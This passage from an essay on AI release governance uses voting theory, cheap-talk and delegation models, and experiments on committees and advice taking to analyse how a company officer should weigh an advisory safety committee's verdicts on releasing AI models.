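Now let a wrongful release cost ten times as much as a wrongful delay, so that *k*, the cost ratio, is 10. All other assumptions return to those of the original example, with independent errors. In the rule that Nitzan and Paroush derived, a difference in costs enters as one more logarithm. The weights in favor of release must now exceed those against it by more than ln 10, or 2.303. (If safe models were more common than unsafe ones, the logarithm of that ratio would count in favor of release. Here they are equally common, so it is zero.)

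- If the officer judges the model safe, release requires 1.386 + 0.847 × margin > 2.303. The margin must be above 1.08. With five voters, margins can only be odd, so it must be at least 3, which means four "safe" votes.
- If the officer judges the model unsafe, release requires −1.386 + 0.847 × margin > 2.303. The margin must be above 4.35, which means all five votes.

When *k* is 10, the officer should hold the model back if the probability that it is unsafe is above 1/(*k* + 1), or 9.1%. If the officer and three of the five members think the model is safe, that probability is still 9.7%, so the officer should override the majority's vote for release despite agreeing with them that the model is safe. A fourth "safe" vote lowers the probability to 1.9%, which is below the cutoff.

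The table compares six ways of deciding. The average loss per decision is in units of one wrongful delay.

| Decision rule | Safe models held back | Unsafe models released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone, following their own verdict | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.10 |
| Officer alone, holding everything back | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Binding vote, three of five to release | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.90 |
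| Binding vote, four of five to release | 47.2% | 3.1% | 0.39 |
| Release only if officer and simple majority both approve | 33.0% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Officer weighing the votes correctly | 54.4% | 0.8% | 0.31 |

An officer deciding alone cannot responsibly release any model, because even one they judge safe has a 20% chance of being unsafe, more than twice the cutoff. The committee makes it possible to release some models responsibly, but a binding vote by simple majority does worse than never releasing anything.

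A simple-majority veto does almost as well as perfect weighing without requiring the officer to know how accurate anyone is, partly because it happens to suit the assumed relative severity of the two errors. When both errors are equally bad, the veto is right only 81.8% of the time, compared with 88.1% for weighing. When *k* is 100, its average loss is 1.80, compared with 0.46 for weighing, because a 3–2 vote is then far too weak a basis for release. A fixed rule can be close to the best one for some relative severities and poor for others, whereas an officer can adjust to the stakes of each model if they estimate those stakes honestly.

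One of Nitzan and Paroush's corollaries is that a decision-maker should not consult the advisers when the prior odds and the costs outweigh all of them combined. Here, that happens when *k* is above about 277. Even six "safe" verdicts out of six would not justify release, so the officer can hold the model back without a vote, and the company needs better tests more than another opinion.

### Why free advice cannot hurt a careful officer

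The officer who weighed the votes correctly never did worse on average than the same officer deciding alone. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true in general. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retraces the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

An officer who sees the committee's vote can choose a different action for each possible vote, while an officer without advice must choose one action for all of them. The advised officer can still choose the same action every time, so the best plan with advice is at least as good as the best plan without it. Mathematically, the sum of the maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Advice improves the best plan unless one action is best after every possible vote.

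In the equal-cost example, the officer yields to a committee they disagree with in 13.0% of decisions. Yielding corrects an error in 10.6% of all decisions and causes an error in 2.5%, for a net gain of 8.1 percentage points. Advice therefore makes some decisions worse, but Good's theorem is about the average, which the officer calculates with their own probabilities.

The proof depends on the officer being free to ignore the advice, which a binding vote prevents. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction for people who cannot settle on a single probability and instead judge each plan by its worst expected result across a range of probabilities. For them, free information can have negative value only if they must act on it.

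A committee can therefore make an officer's decisions worse only if its advice is costly, slow or dishonest, or if the officer misjudges it. Cost and delay are the easiest of these to calculate. If any wrong decision costs $100 million, advice that prevents 8.1 errors per 100 decisions is worth $8.1 million per decision. A review that costs more than that, including the value of the time it takes, isn't worth holding.

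A committee can weaken people's incentive to work carefully, and this can make decisions worse. Suppose the members' accuracy drops from 70% to 60%. An officer who is still right 80% of the time should then yield only to a unanimous vote, and reaches 80.7%, so the committee adds almost nothing. If the officer also becomes less careful and drops to 75%, the best possible weighing gives 76.9%, which is worse than a careful officer with no committee. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that getting advice does not itself make the officer less accurate. Advisers may also slant what they report to get the outcome they want, and *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) constructs a game with an informed sender in which extra initial information leaves the receiver worse off.

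The 79.1% result above arose because the officer mistook five copies of one signal for five separate opinions. The officer can also make the opposite mistake and give honest, independent votes too little weight. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually weigh advice.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

A company can also change how many people must approve a release and the order in which they see it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three ways for an organization to accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, and each level sees only the projects that the level below approved. In a polyarchy, one unit's approval is enough, and another unit looks at a project only if the previous one rejected it. In a committee, all members evaluate the project at once, and the organization accepts it if enough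 of them approve.

The economists assumed that everyone has the same ability and can communicate only a yes or a no. Applied to five reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, with safe and unsafe models equally common, their formulas give these results:

| Structure | Safe models held back | Unsafe models released | Average number of reviews per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, all five must approve | 83.2% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
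| Committee, four must approve | 47.2% | 3.1% | 5 |
| Committee, three must approve | 16.3% | 16.3% | 5 |
| Polyarchy, one approval is enough | 0.2% | 83.2% | 2.1 |

The hierarchy almost eliminates wrongful release but causes many more wrongful delays, and the polyarchy does the reverse. If the two errors are equally harmful, both structures are right only 58.3% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer. A committee can balance the two errors by changing the number of votes it requires. Sah and Stiglitz show that it should require more votes when bad projects are more common or more harmful. When members make the two kinds of error equally often, the required number should also move closer to a simple majority as they become better judges. In the example with *k* at 10, a committee deciding by itself should require four votes, but three are enough once each member is right more than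 90.9% of the time.

This flexibility requires more reviews, since all five committee members look at every model, while reviews in the other two structures often stop early. The committee may still save time. If losses from delay grow with the number of evaluations done one after another, hierarchies lose the most and committees the least. Sah and Stiglitz add that this would change if members spend a long time talking to each other, as members of a release committee presumably do.

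Each of the three structures has a fixed rule that turns approvals into a decision, so none of them is an advisory committee. An officer with an advisory committee can imitate any of them, for example by releasing only when everyone approves or by releasing when anyone does, and can change the rule from one AI model to the next. Giving the committee a binding veto creates a two-level hierarchy in which both the committee and the officer must approve a release. This reduces wrongful releases but increases wrongful delays compared with leaving the decision to either alone, as long as both judge as carefully as before. Sah and Stiglitz mostly hold individual error rates fixed, so their comparison doesn't account for reviewers who become less careful because others will check the same model.

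In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz judged that the conditions under which polyarchies outperform hierarchies are more plausible than those under which they don't. They were considering economic projects in general, and their conclusion does not carry over to a release that could do great harm. With five reviewers and *k* at 10, the average loss is 4.16 for the polyarchy and 0.43 for the hierarchy.

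Yet the AI industry resembles a polyarchy. If five developers can each build a model with the same dangerous capability, the capability reaches the public as soon as one of them releases it. If each leaves the decision to an officer who is wrong 20% of the time, and the officers err independently, an unsafe capability is released 67.2% of the time. If all five officers instead weigh their committees' votes by the rule for *k* = 10, it is released 4.0% of the time. Developers who use similar tests would tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between the two rates would probably be smaller. But a single developer that drops its committee can undo much of the benefit of the other four committees, because its officer alone would release an unsafe model 20% of the time.

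## Models of advice that the decision-maker can ignore

These calculations assumed that members vote honestly. But members who are more cautious than the officer have a reason to exaggerate their concerns, and an officer who expects this will discount what they say. Economists call such advice cheap talk because members face no direct penalty for what they say, the officer cannot check it, and it binds nobody.

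### How a difference in aims makes advice coarser

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel developed the standard theory of cheap talk. A sender observes a fact, expressed as a number, and sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in.

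The worked example in Dean's lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2017), can be adapted to AI release decisions. Suppose the officer chooses how widely to release a model, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone). The committee learns from its review which breadth it prefers, *m*. The officer knows only that all values of *m* from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and wants a release broader than *m* by a fixed amount, *a*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the breadth it wants and the breadth the officer chooses.

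Let *a* be 0.1. If the officer took the committee's number at face value, a committee that wanted 0.6 would say 0.5, because the officer would add 0.1. The officer would see through this and add more, the committee would go lower still, and exact numbers would stop meaning anything. But two vague messages survive:

- "Release it narrowly" means that *m* is below 0.7. It is then 0.35 on average, and the officer chooses 0.45.
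- "Release it widely" means that *m* is above 0.7. It is then 0.85 on average, and the officer chooses 0.95.

A committee that wants 0.6 no longer has a reason to lie, because the true message gets it 0.45, which is 0.15 too narrow, while the false one gets it 0.95, which is 0.35 too wide. The cutoff is 0.7 because a committee that wants exactly that gets an outcome 0.25 away from it with either message.

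With *p* messages, the cutoffs are *m*ᵢ = −2*ai*² + (1/*p* + 2*ap*)*i*. Each interval is 4*a* narrower than the one below it, so only a few fit between 0 and 1. In the table, the officer's typical error is the root mean square difference between the breadth the officer chooses and the breadth the officer would have chosen knowing *m*.

| Gap in aims, *a* | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Officer's typical error |
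|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

The lowest interval is always the widest, so a cautious committee's warnings are vaguer than its endorsements. When *a* is 0.1, "release it narrowly" covers everything from an AI model that nobody should have to one that most people could safely use. The officer cannot tell from this advice whether the committee is mildly concerned or alarmed, and would not believe the committee if it tried to specify.

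Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages are random and the receiver ignores them, so even this much communication isn't guaranteed. An officer who never listens and a committee that has stopped trying to give useful advice can continue this way indefinitely, because neither gains by changing alone.

Cheap-talk models describe a release committee's opinions well, such as its view on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. They describe its reports of test scores less well, because the officer can look up the scores. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories of verifiable disclosure, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie.

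The gap between the advisers' aims and the officer's may also be small. OpenAI's leadership appoints its own advisers and can choose people who think as it does, and advisers paid in company shares lose money from a delay, as the officer does. Either would make advice more detailed. But if the officer gives too little weight to harm outside the company, advisers with the same aims will too, and their detailed advice will help the officer pursue the wrong goal.

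Another option is to consult people who lean in opposite directions, such as someone from the safety team and someone from the product team. Lu (2017) analyzed a version of the theory with several advisers and found that consulting advisers with small and opposite biases is desirable, although the decision-maker still doesn't learn everything.

### Votes that tell the officer nothing

*Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (Levit and Malenko, 2010) studies votes that a company's management can disregard even when a majority of shareholders supports the proposal. The paper finds that such a vote conveys no information when the interests of management and shareholders are not closely aligned, whereas a binding vote always conveys some.

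The five-member committee from the voting examples, whose members are each right 70% of the time, illustrates this. Suppose the officer has no verdict of their own and considers a wrongful release as bad as wrongly holding a model back (*k* = 1), while the members consider it ten times as bad (*k* = 10). If all the members voted honestly, the officer would hold an AI model back after three "unsafe" votes. The members would want to hold it back after only two, because a 3–2 vote for "safe" leaves a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, which is above their cutoff of 9.1%.

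A member's vote changes the decision only when the other four split 2–2. A member who privately thinks the AI model is safe knows that, given such a split, there is still a 30% chance that it is unsafe, and therefore votes "unsafe". Every member reasons this way, so every AI model gets a 5–0 vote against it and the officer learns nothing about which models are safe.

The officer could require more "unsafe" votes before holding back, but this would only give members a stronger reason to exaggerate. In this example, the officer can learn from the votes only if the members' *k* is no more than about 5.4 times the officer's. This is because changing one vote from "safe" to "unsafe" multiplies the odds of danger by 2.33², or about 5.4, and that one change must be enough to move the evidence from a level at which the members would still release to a level at which the officer would hold back.

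A binding vote avoids the problem because nobody can raise the number of votes it requires. If three "unsafe" votes are enough to hold back an AI model, members who think it safe vote "unsafe" about 74% of the time. They sometimes vote "safe" because, when exaggeration is common, the remaining "safe" votes are strong evidence of safety. So the result still depends partly on what the members know. Levit and Malenko also found cases in which a non-binding vote conveys more information than a binding one, so shareholders might sometimes prefer their votes to be advisory.

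An extension of the model adds an activist investor who can discipline management, for instance by trying to replace the directors. This makes the vote more informative only if the activist's interests differ substantially from the shareholders'. A plausible explanation is that voters are more careful not to exaggerate when somebody might overreact to the result. If a regulator would halt a company's whole research program after a 5–0 warning, committee members who only want another month of testing have a reason to vote honestly. They would not have that reason if the regulator shared their aims.

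Outsiders can apply pressure only if they learn about the recommendation, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it. Advisers can also make a dispute public by resigning, as members of an ethics board did at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons.

Unlike shareholders, members of a release committee can give reasons as well as votes, and the officer can question them, which could make their advice more useful. But OpenAI's advisers need leadership to renew their one-year terms, while shareholders don't depend on management for their shares. The advisers may therefore worry more about pleasing the officer than about changing the decision.

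### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

An officer who cannot get detailed advice might do better to let the committee decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a principal (the person with the right to decide) prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over asking for advice, unless the conflict between them is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

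In the example of how widely to release an AI model, a committee that decides for itself always chooses *m*, so it misses the officer's preferred breadth by *a*. When *a* is 0.1, the officer's error is 0.10 under delegation and typically 0.18 with advice. When *a* is 0.25, the errors are 0.25 and 0.29, so the officer should delegate even though the committee's advice would no longer be useful. The officer does better by deciding alone only when *a* is above 0.29.

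As a compromise, the officer could delegate the decision but keep the right to reject the committee's choice. Dessein found that this typically makes the principal (here, the officer) worse off unless the two sides' interests conflict extremely, presumably because the agent (the committee) then proposes what the principal will accept. He also identified cases in which delegating to an intermediary is best. OpenAI's chief executive could, for example, give the release decision to someone whose views lie between the chief executive's and the committee's.

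The advantage of delegation depends partly on the decision being a matter of degree. If the only choice is yes or no, and the officer has no information beyond a recommendation convincing enough to follow, advice and delegation lead to the same result. Dessein also judges each arrangement only by the principal's interests. A public that wants to know who answers for a release may prefer that the officer keep the decision, even if the decision is somewhat less accurate.

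The comparison can also change when experts choose what to investigate. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* finds that an expert who makes the decision learns which action is best for the expert, while an expert who has to persuade a decision-maker may gather information equally useful to both. A committee that can only advise may therefore ask for tests that the officer cares about too.

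### Formal and real authority

A committee can also end up making a decision even if no one has delegated it to them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows little about the matter will usually approve the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse.

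In one theory, a boss learns the facts with probability *E* and a subordinate learns them with probability *e*. Here the officer is the boss and the committee is the subordinate. An informed officer chooses what they prefer, and an uninformed officer accepts the recommendation of an informed committee. The committee therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If neither is informed, the company does nothing, which here means not releasing the AI model.

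Committee members have less reason to study the evidence if an informed officer is likely to overrule them, so *e* falls as *E* rises. The table is based on the assumption that *e* = 0.9 × (1 − *E*).

| Who controls the decision | Busy officer, *E* = 0.1 | Well-prepared officer, *E* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The officer, from their own knowledge | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| The committee, through its recommendation | 72.9% | 14.4% |
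| Nobody is informed | 17.1% | 25.6% |

The busy officer has all the formal authority but almost no real authority. The well-prepared officer regains control, but the committee then does so little work that nobody is informed in a quarter of cases. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an organization does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates can then trust that their proposals will count.

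Urgency has a similar effect. The less time a boss has before a product becomes obsolete, the more likely the boss is to approve it after a cursory look. A chief executive who expects a competitor to launch next week is in this position, and so are overseers who get involved late. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. The same could happen to the directors on OpenAI's safety committee if leadership briefs them only days before a launch.

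A subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's also does better by withholding background information that would help the boss investigate. An officer with a cautious committee might therefore hear its conclusion but not the doubts about the tests that would have led the officer to a different one.

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. They also suggest looking at whom people in the organization lobby. If engineers who want an early launch lobby the chair of the advisory group more than the chief executive, the chair probably has a good deal of real authority.

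The theory assumes that an uninformed boss expects to gain something by accepting the proposal. This may not hold for a dangerous AI model, where one bad release could outweigh many good ones, so an uninformed officer could sensibly refuse. The theory also leaves out the staff who run the tests and write the Capabilities Report. The committee depends on them, and if its members are busy too, those staff may have the real authority over both the committee and the officer.

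### Hamilton's case for one decision-maker

When one person has the right to decide but others have the influence, outsiders may blame the wrong party. Alexander Hamilton made this argument in *The Federalist 70*, a 1788 essay urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution and its single president. He argued that one person acts with more decision, secrecy and speed than a group, and that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility".

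He distinguished two kinds of responsibility, to censure and to punishment, which correspond roughly to accountability and liability. He thought censure was more important, because officials much more often lose the public's trust than commit a punishable offense. Both depend on knowing who did what. A leader with a council can always claim that the council overruled him or was too divided to agree on anything better, and few people will bother to check.

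In Hamilton's example, New York's governor shared the power to appoint officials with a council. After scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell whose influence had been decisive.

These arguments apply best to a council whose consent the leader needs. Hamilton listed New Jersey among the states with a truly single executive, although its governor had a council, because he believed that the council's resolutions did not bind the governor. An officer with an advisory committee likewise cannot truthfully claim to have been overruled, but can still claim to have followed advice. Hamilton objected to that excuse too. He wrote that a council to a leader who is himself responsible is usually an obstacle to his good intentions and "almost always a cloak to his faults".

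Hamilton made an exception for Britain, where the law did not let anyone hold the king to account. It made sense there to hold the king's councilors answerable for their advice, even though he could ignore it. A chief executive who firmly controls the board might be more like this king than like an elected governor. If nobody can effectively discipline the officer, having advisers who must answer for their recommendations is better than having no one accountable.

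Hamilton valued quick decisions most in war, and said that in a legislature they more often do harm than good. Withdrawing an AI model during an attack resembles war, but a first release is closer to passing a law, because the company usually cannot fully undo it. This suggests that a single officer should decide on emergency withdrawals, and that a company should deliberate more before a launch.

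### Shared blame and effort

Hamilton was concerned with whether the public can tell who is to blame. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that sharing responsibility also affects how hard people work. In his theory of moral hazard in teams, effort is a burden to each member, and everyone can see only the joint result. If the members split the entire result among themselves, no split gives all of them a reason to make the right amount of effort.

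Suppose that reading the test results carefully takes effort worth 3 units and reduces the expected loss from a bad decision by 10 units. An officer who bears the whole loss will read them carefully. If the officer and five committee members share the loss equally, each saves only 1.67 units by reading carefully, so none of them does, although the group would gain a net 7 units from each careful reader. This supports Hamilton's argument for making one person responsible.

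But Holmström's solution can also work with more than one decision-maker, because someone outside the team can impose the full consequence on every member. If the board would penalize each of the six people by the full 10, each would again have a reason to read. A group weakens responsibility when its members split the blame, and a board can prevent this by holding the officer fully accountable for the decision and each adviser fully accountable for the advice.

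In the usual advisory arrangement, the officer is accountable for everything and the members for very little, so the members have little reason to work. Paying them in shares is a weak remedy. If the company loses $1 billion, an adviser who owns 0.01% of it loses $100,000 and bears none of the harm to anyone else.

Holmström's assumption that individual effort is invisible may also fail, because a company can ask each member for a signed opinion. But under majority rule, according to Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), voters who face consequences for their own votes as well as for the outcome can free-ride on one another, because a single vote often doesn't change the outcome. In the five-member committee, a member's vote is decisive only when the other four split 2–2, which happens in 26.5% of cases. In the rest, the member can cast the vote that looks best without affecting the outcome. Breitmoser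 and Valasek argue that requiring consensus reduces this problem by spreading responsibility equally.

### Why committees show a united front

Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, studied committees whose members initially agree on a project's value, receive private information about it, share this information and then vote. The members want to make a good decision, but they also want others to think them well informed. Visser and Swank found that this concern for reputation gives members a reason to hide their disagreements, so committees present a united front.

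Well-informed people tend to reach the same conclusion, so disagreement between experts suggests that at least one is badly informed. Suppose half of all experts are always right, the other half guess, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. The probability that a given expert is well informed rises from 50% to 60% if a second expert agrees, and drops to 33% if the second disagrees. Both experts therefore look better informed if they settle their disagreement in private.

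This would hurt the officer who overrode only 3–2 votes in the earlier example, where both kinds of error were equally bad. An officer who never learns the margin can't tell when to override the committee, and so should always follow the majority, which is right more often than the officer. Accuracy then drops from 88.1% to 83.7%, the same as under a binding vote, even though the officer can still ignore the advice.

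Concern for reputation also makes the unconventional decision more attractive to committee members, because a committee that goes against the usual choice appears to have strong evidence on which its members agree. Members may therefore be too ready to recommend holding back an AI model if the company normally releases them, or releasing one if it normally waits.

Visser and Swank found that members may also manipulate the information they share and vote strategically if their preferences differ considerably from those of the member with the decisive vote. The chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes any final decisions needed for the group, so members who disagree strongly with the chair would be the most tempted to slant their evidence.

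In Visser and Swank's theory, the committee makes the decision itself and cares about its reputation with an outside audience. OpenAI did not name its advisers when it introduced the group, so their main audience is probably leadership and their colleagues. That audience may be more demanding, since colleagues who hear the discussion can notice when a member hasn't done the reading, even if the public never finds out. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) examines reputation among fellow members when nobody ever learns whether the decision was right, as often happens after a company holds back an AI model.

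Publishing the discussion would not necessarily reveal the disagreements. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that members who must publish verbatim transcripts will meet privately beforehand, and they look for evidence of this at the US Federal Reserve. Asking members to record a verdict before they discuss the case has the same weakness, because members who expect to be asked can talk in advance.

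## Experiments on groups, advisers and accountable individuals

In these models, a committee's value depends on how well its members pool what they know and how far the officer moves toward their advice. Researchers can measure both by giving people a task with a known right answer. Many experiments compare groups that decide together with people who decide alone, so they test a committee that votes rather than one that advises. In others, one person decides after getting advice from someone else, which is much closer to an officer with an advisory committee.

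### Groups and individuals in simulated interest-rate decisions

After serving as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve Board, the economist Alan Blinder believed that committees are slow to act. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this belief in 40 sessions. In each, five people, mostly Princeton University students, did the same task alone and as a group.

In half of the sessions, the players watched a computer draw red and blue balls from an urn. The urn started with equal numbers of each color and changed to 70% of one color during the first ten draws. The players had to guess which color had become more common. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw between the change and the guess. In the other sessions, the players set the interest rate of a simulated economy for 20 quarters and lost points when unemployment moved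 away from 5% or inflation from 2%. At a random moment, demand rose or fell permanently, and the players had to detect the shift despite random noise and respond to it.

Groups made fewer mistakes in both tasks. They guessed the wrong color in 10.7% of rounds, compared with 15.7% for individuals. In the simulated economy, their first move was in the wrong direction in 9.5% of games, again compared with 15.7% for individuals. Groups also needed no more data than individuals did, which surprised Blinder and Morgan. But they measured speed in draws and quarters rather than minutes, and they were "quite certain" that groups took more time in the urn task. A release committee could likewise take longer than a single officer to decide, even if it asks for no more tests.

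Whether a group needed a majority or unanimity made almost no difference. Once three or four players agreed, the others usually joined them at once. These players were mostly strangers with no professional reputation to protect, so a united front can form even without the motives that Visser and Swank described. An officer who hears only the final vote may therefore see a 5–0 result from a committee that was initially split 3–2.

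Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five. Each member entered an interest rate and the computer applied the median. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. Much of that gap reflects learning, because individuals' average rose from 23 in the first round to 53 in the last. In the last four rounds individuals averaged 51, still 17 points below the committees, which had played earlier and with less practice.

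Some of the gain came from outvoting players who did very badly. But the committees also averaged 12.9 points more than their own median player did in the last four rounds, so playing together must have helped in some other way.

A company presumably picks an officer who is better than average, so the best member is a harder and more relevant comparison. The LSE committees did not beat the member who did best in the last four rounds, though they beat the other four members. Choosing the top scorer afterwards overstates that player's skill, because part of the score was luck, and a company has to choose its officer in advance.

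Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley, and gave 22 of the 42 groups a leader. The leader, the member who had scored highest alone, announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. The table gives average scores in the four experiments. The LSE game deducted four times as much for each miss, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

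| Experiment | Groups | Average score alone | Average score in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, Princeton | 20 groups of five | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Interest rates, Princeton | 20 groups of five | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Interest rates, Berkeley | 42 groups of four or eight | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| Interest rates, LSE | 34 groups of five | 41 | 68 |

Groups with a leader did no better than groups without one. Adjusted for members' ability, their scores were 0.16 points lower, with a standard error of 0.74, so having a leader is unlikely to raise a group's score by more than about 1.3 points. Members' average ability predicted a group's score better than the leader's ability did.

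These leaders had much less power than an accountable officer. They could not override a majority, ties were rare, and all group members had the same goal. Blinder and Morgan also warned that leadership might matter more in a crisis, or after the leader has had time to earn the group's respect. We can therefore learn little about overrides from this result, but it suggests that giving the most skilled member the largest stake isn't enough to improve a group's decisions.

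Discussion didn't help at LSE either. Committees whose members could talk averaged 67 points, and those whose members could only see each other's votes averaged 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When everyone has the same data, an officer might lose little by collecting written votes instead of holding a meeting, but the members of a release committee often know different things.

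### Evidence that stays with one member

Suppose a three-member committee faces what psychologists call a hidden profile. It has three reasons to release an AI model and six to hold it back, all equally important. Every member knows all three reasons for release, but each knows only two of the reasons against, and no two members know the same ones. Each member therefore counts three reasons for and two against, and the committee votes 3–0 for release, although its combined evidence favors holding the model back by six to three.

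Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile design in 1985 with groups of students choosing among candidates. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had only part of it and the group had to pool what they knew, 18% did. A meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) confirmed that groups often fail to share what only one member knows. Groups that brought up more of this information tended to decide better.

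Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, tested board members rather than students. They put 141 board members of Dutch nonprofit organizations in groups of three, and each group had to choose one of three candidates for a management job. The best candidate had seven good characteristics and three bad ones, while the other two each had four good and six bad. Each participant's information sheet showed only some of these characteristics, and made the best candidate look like the worst.

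In a trial run, all eight board members who saw the complete profiles picked the best candidate. In the experiment, only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) picked the best candidate. In 35 groups, at least two members had privately preferred the same candidate before they talked, and 29 of those groups chose that person. The members' confidence did not indicate whether they had chosen well.

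Coffeng and colleagues also gave half of the groups a discussion procedure. Some members had to speak for a candidate drawn at random, and others filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure found the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without one, but those who used a procedure felt they had weighed the pros and cons better. The samples were small, and whether participants got a procedure depended on which meeting they attended, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

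Some evidence supports formal dissent. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a 2013 study by Waddell and colleagues, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. Coffeng and colleagues caution that the improvement appeared in a subset of only 25 groups. A company can reasonably appoint a devil's advocate to its release committee, but it shouldn't count on better decisions.

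The Dutch board members worked from memory and had at most 15 minutes to talk, whereas OpenAI's advisers get a written Capabilities Report. Such a report gives everyone the same facts, which should make a hidden profile less likely. It can't help with facts its writers left out, such as an engineer's private doubt about a test.

A hidden profile also undermines the rule of deferring to large majorities, because members can each reason well and still vote unanimously for the wrong option. An officer could ask each member separately for a fact that the others may not know. These experiments did not test asking this way, but it addresses the problem more directly than a longer discussion would.

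### How people use advice they can ignore

In a judge-adviser experiment, one person (the judge) estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers calculate how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a judge gives to advice ranges from 0, if the judge ignores it, to 1, if the judge adopts it completely. If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5.

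People usually move less than that toward an adviser's opinion. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that decision-makers give advice less weight than their own opinion. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Decision-makers moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice. The decision-maker's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

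Differences of this size can change a release decision. Suppose an officer puts the chance that an AI model is unsafe at 3%, and the committee puts it at 17%. At the earlier cost ratio of 10 to 1, the cutoff for release is 9.1%. An officer who moves 37% of the way toward the committee's estimate ends at 8.2% and releases the model. One who moves 48% of the way ends at 9.7% and holds it back. The committee's evidence is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on how good the officer thinks the advisers are.

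Discounting advice reduces accuracy more when there are several advisers. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. The table shows how large the loss of accuracy could be if the officer and the advisers are equally accurate and err independently. It sets one person's typical error at 100 and assumes that a judge who discounts gives the advisers' average a weight of 30%.

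| Advisers | Best weight for their average | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71 | 76 |
| 2 | 67% | 58 | 73 |
| 4 | 80% | 45 | 72 |
| 8 | 89% | 33 | 71 |

Discounting advice barely matters when the officer has one adviser, but it more than doubles the error when there are eight. A company that adds members to its committee may therefore gain almost nothing unless the officer also gives the committee's advice more weight. But if all eight advisers make the same error, giving their average a weight of 30% happens to be close to the best choice.

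The average weight people give advice can also hide very different behavior. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) puts the typical average at about 0.3 but says that people may be mixing strategies. A judge who ignores advice 40% of the time and moves halfway to the adviser's estimate the other 60% has an average weight of exactly 0.3. *Seeking advice* likewise notes that people combine advice with their own estimate in only some cases. If an officer behaves this way, the company needs to find out on which releases the officer ignores advice, rather than get the officer to give it slightly more weight every time.

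Confidence is one likely reason people discount advice. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people discounted advice when they were confident in their first answer and had little trust in the adviser. But *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* (2024) found no simple correlation between confidence and advice-taking, although more confident people took less advice in an exploratory analysis that allowed for other factors.

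Power may make this worse. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, links power to overconfidence that leads people to discount advice. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* (2025) distinguishes power over other people from personal power, meaning independence from unwanted influence. It proposes that power over others makes people less inclined to seek advice, while people with personal power remain open to it. A chief executive usually has both, so the net effect on a release decision is hard to predict.

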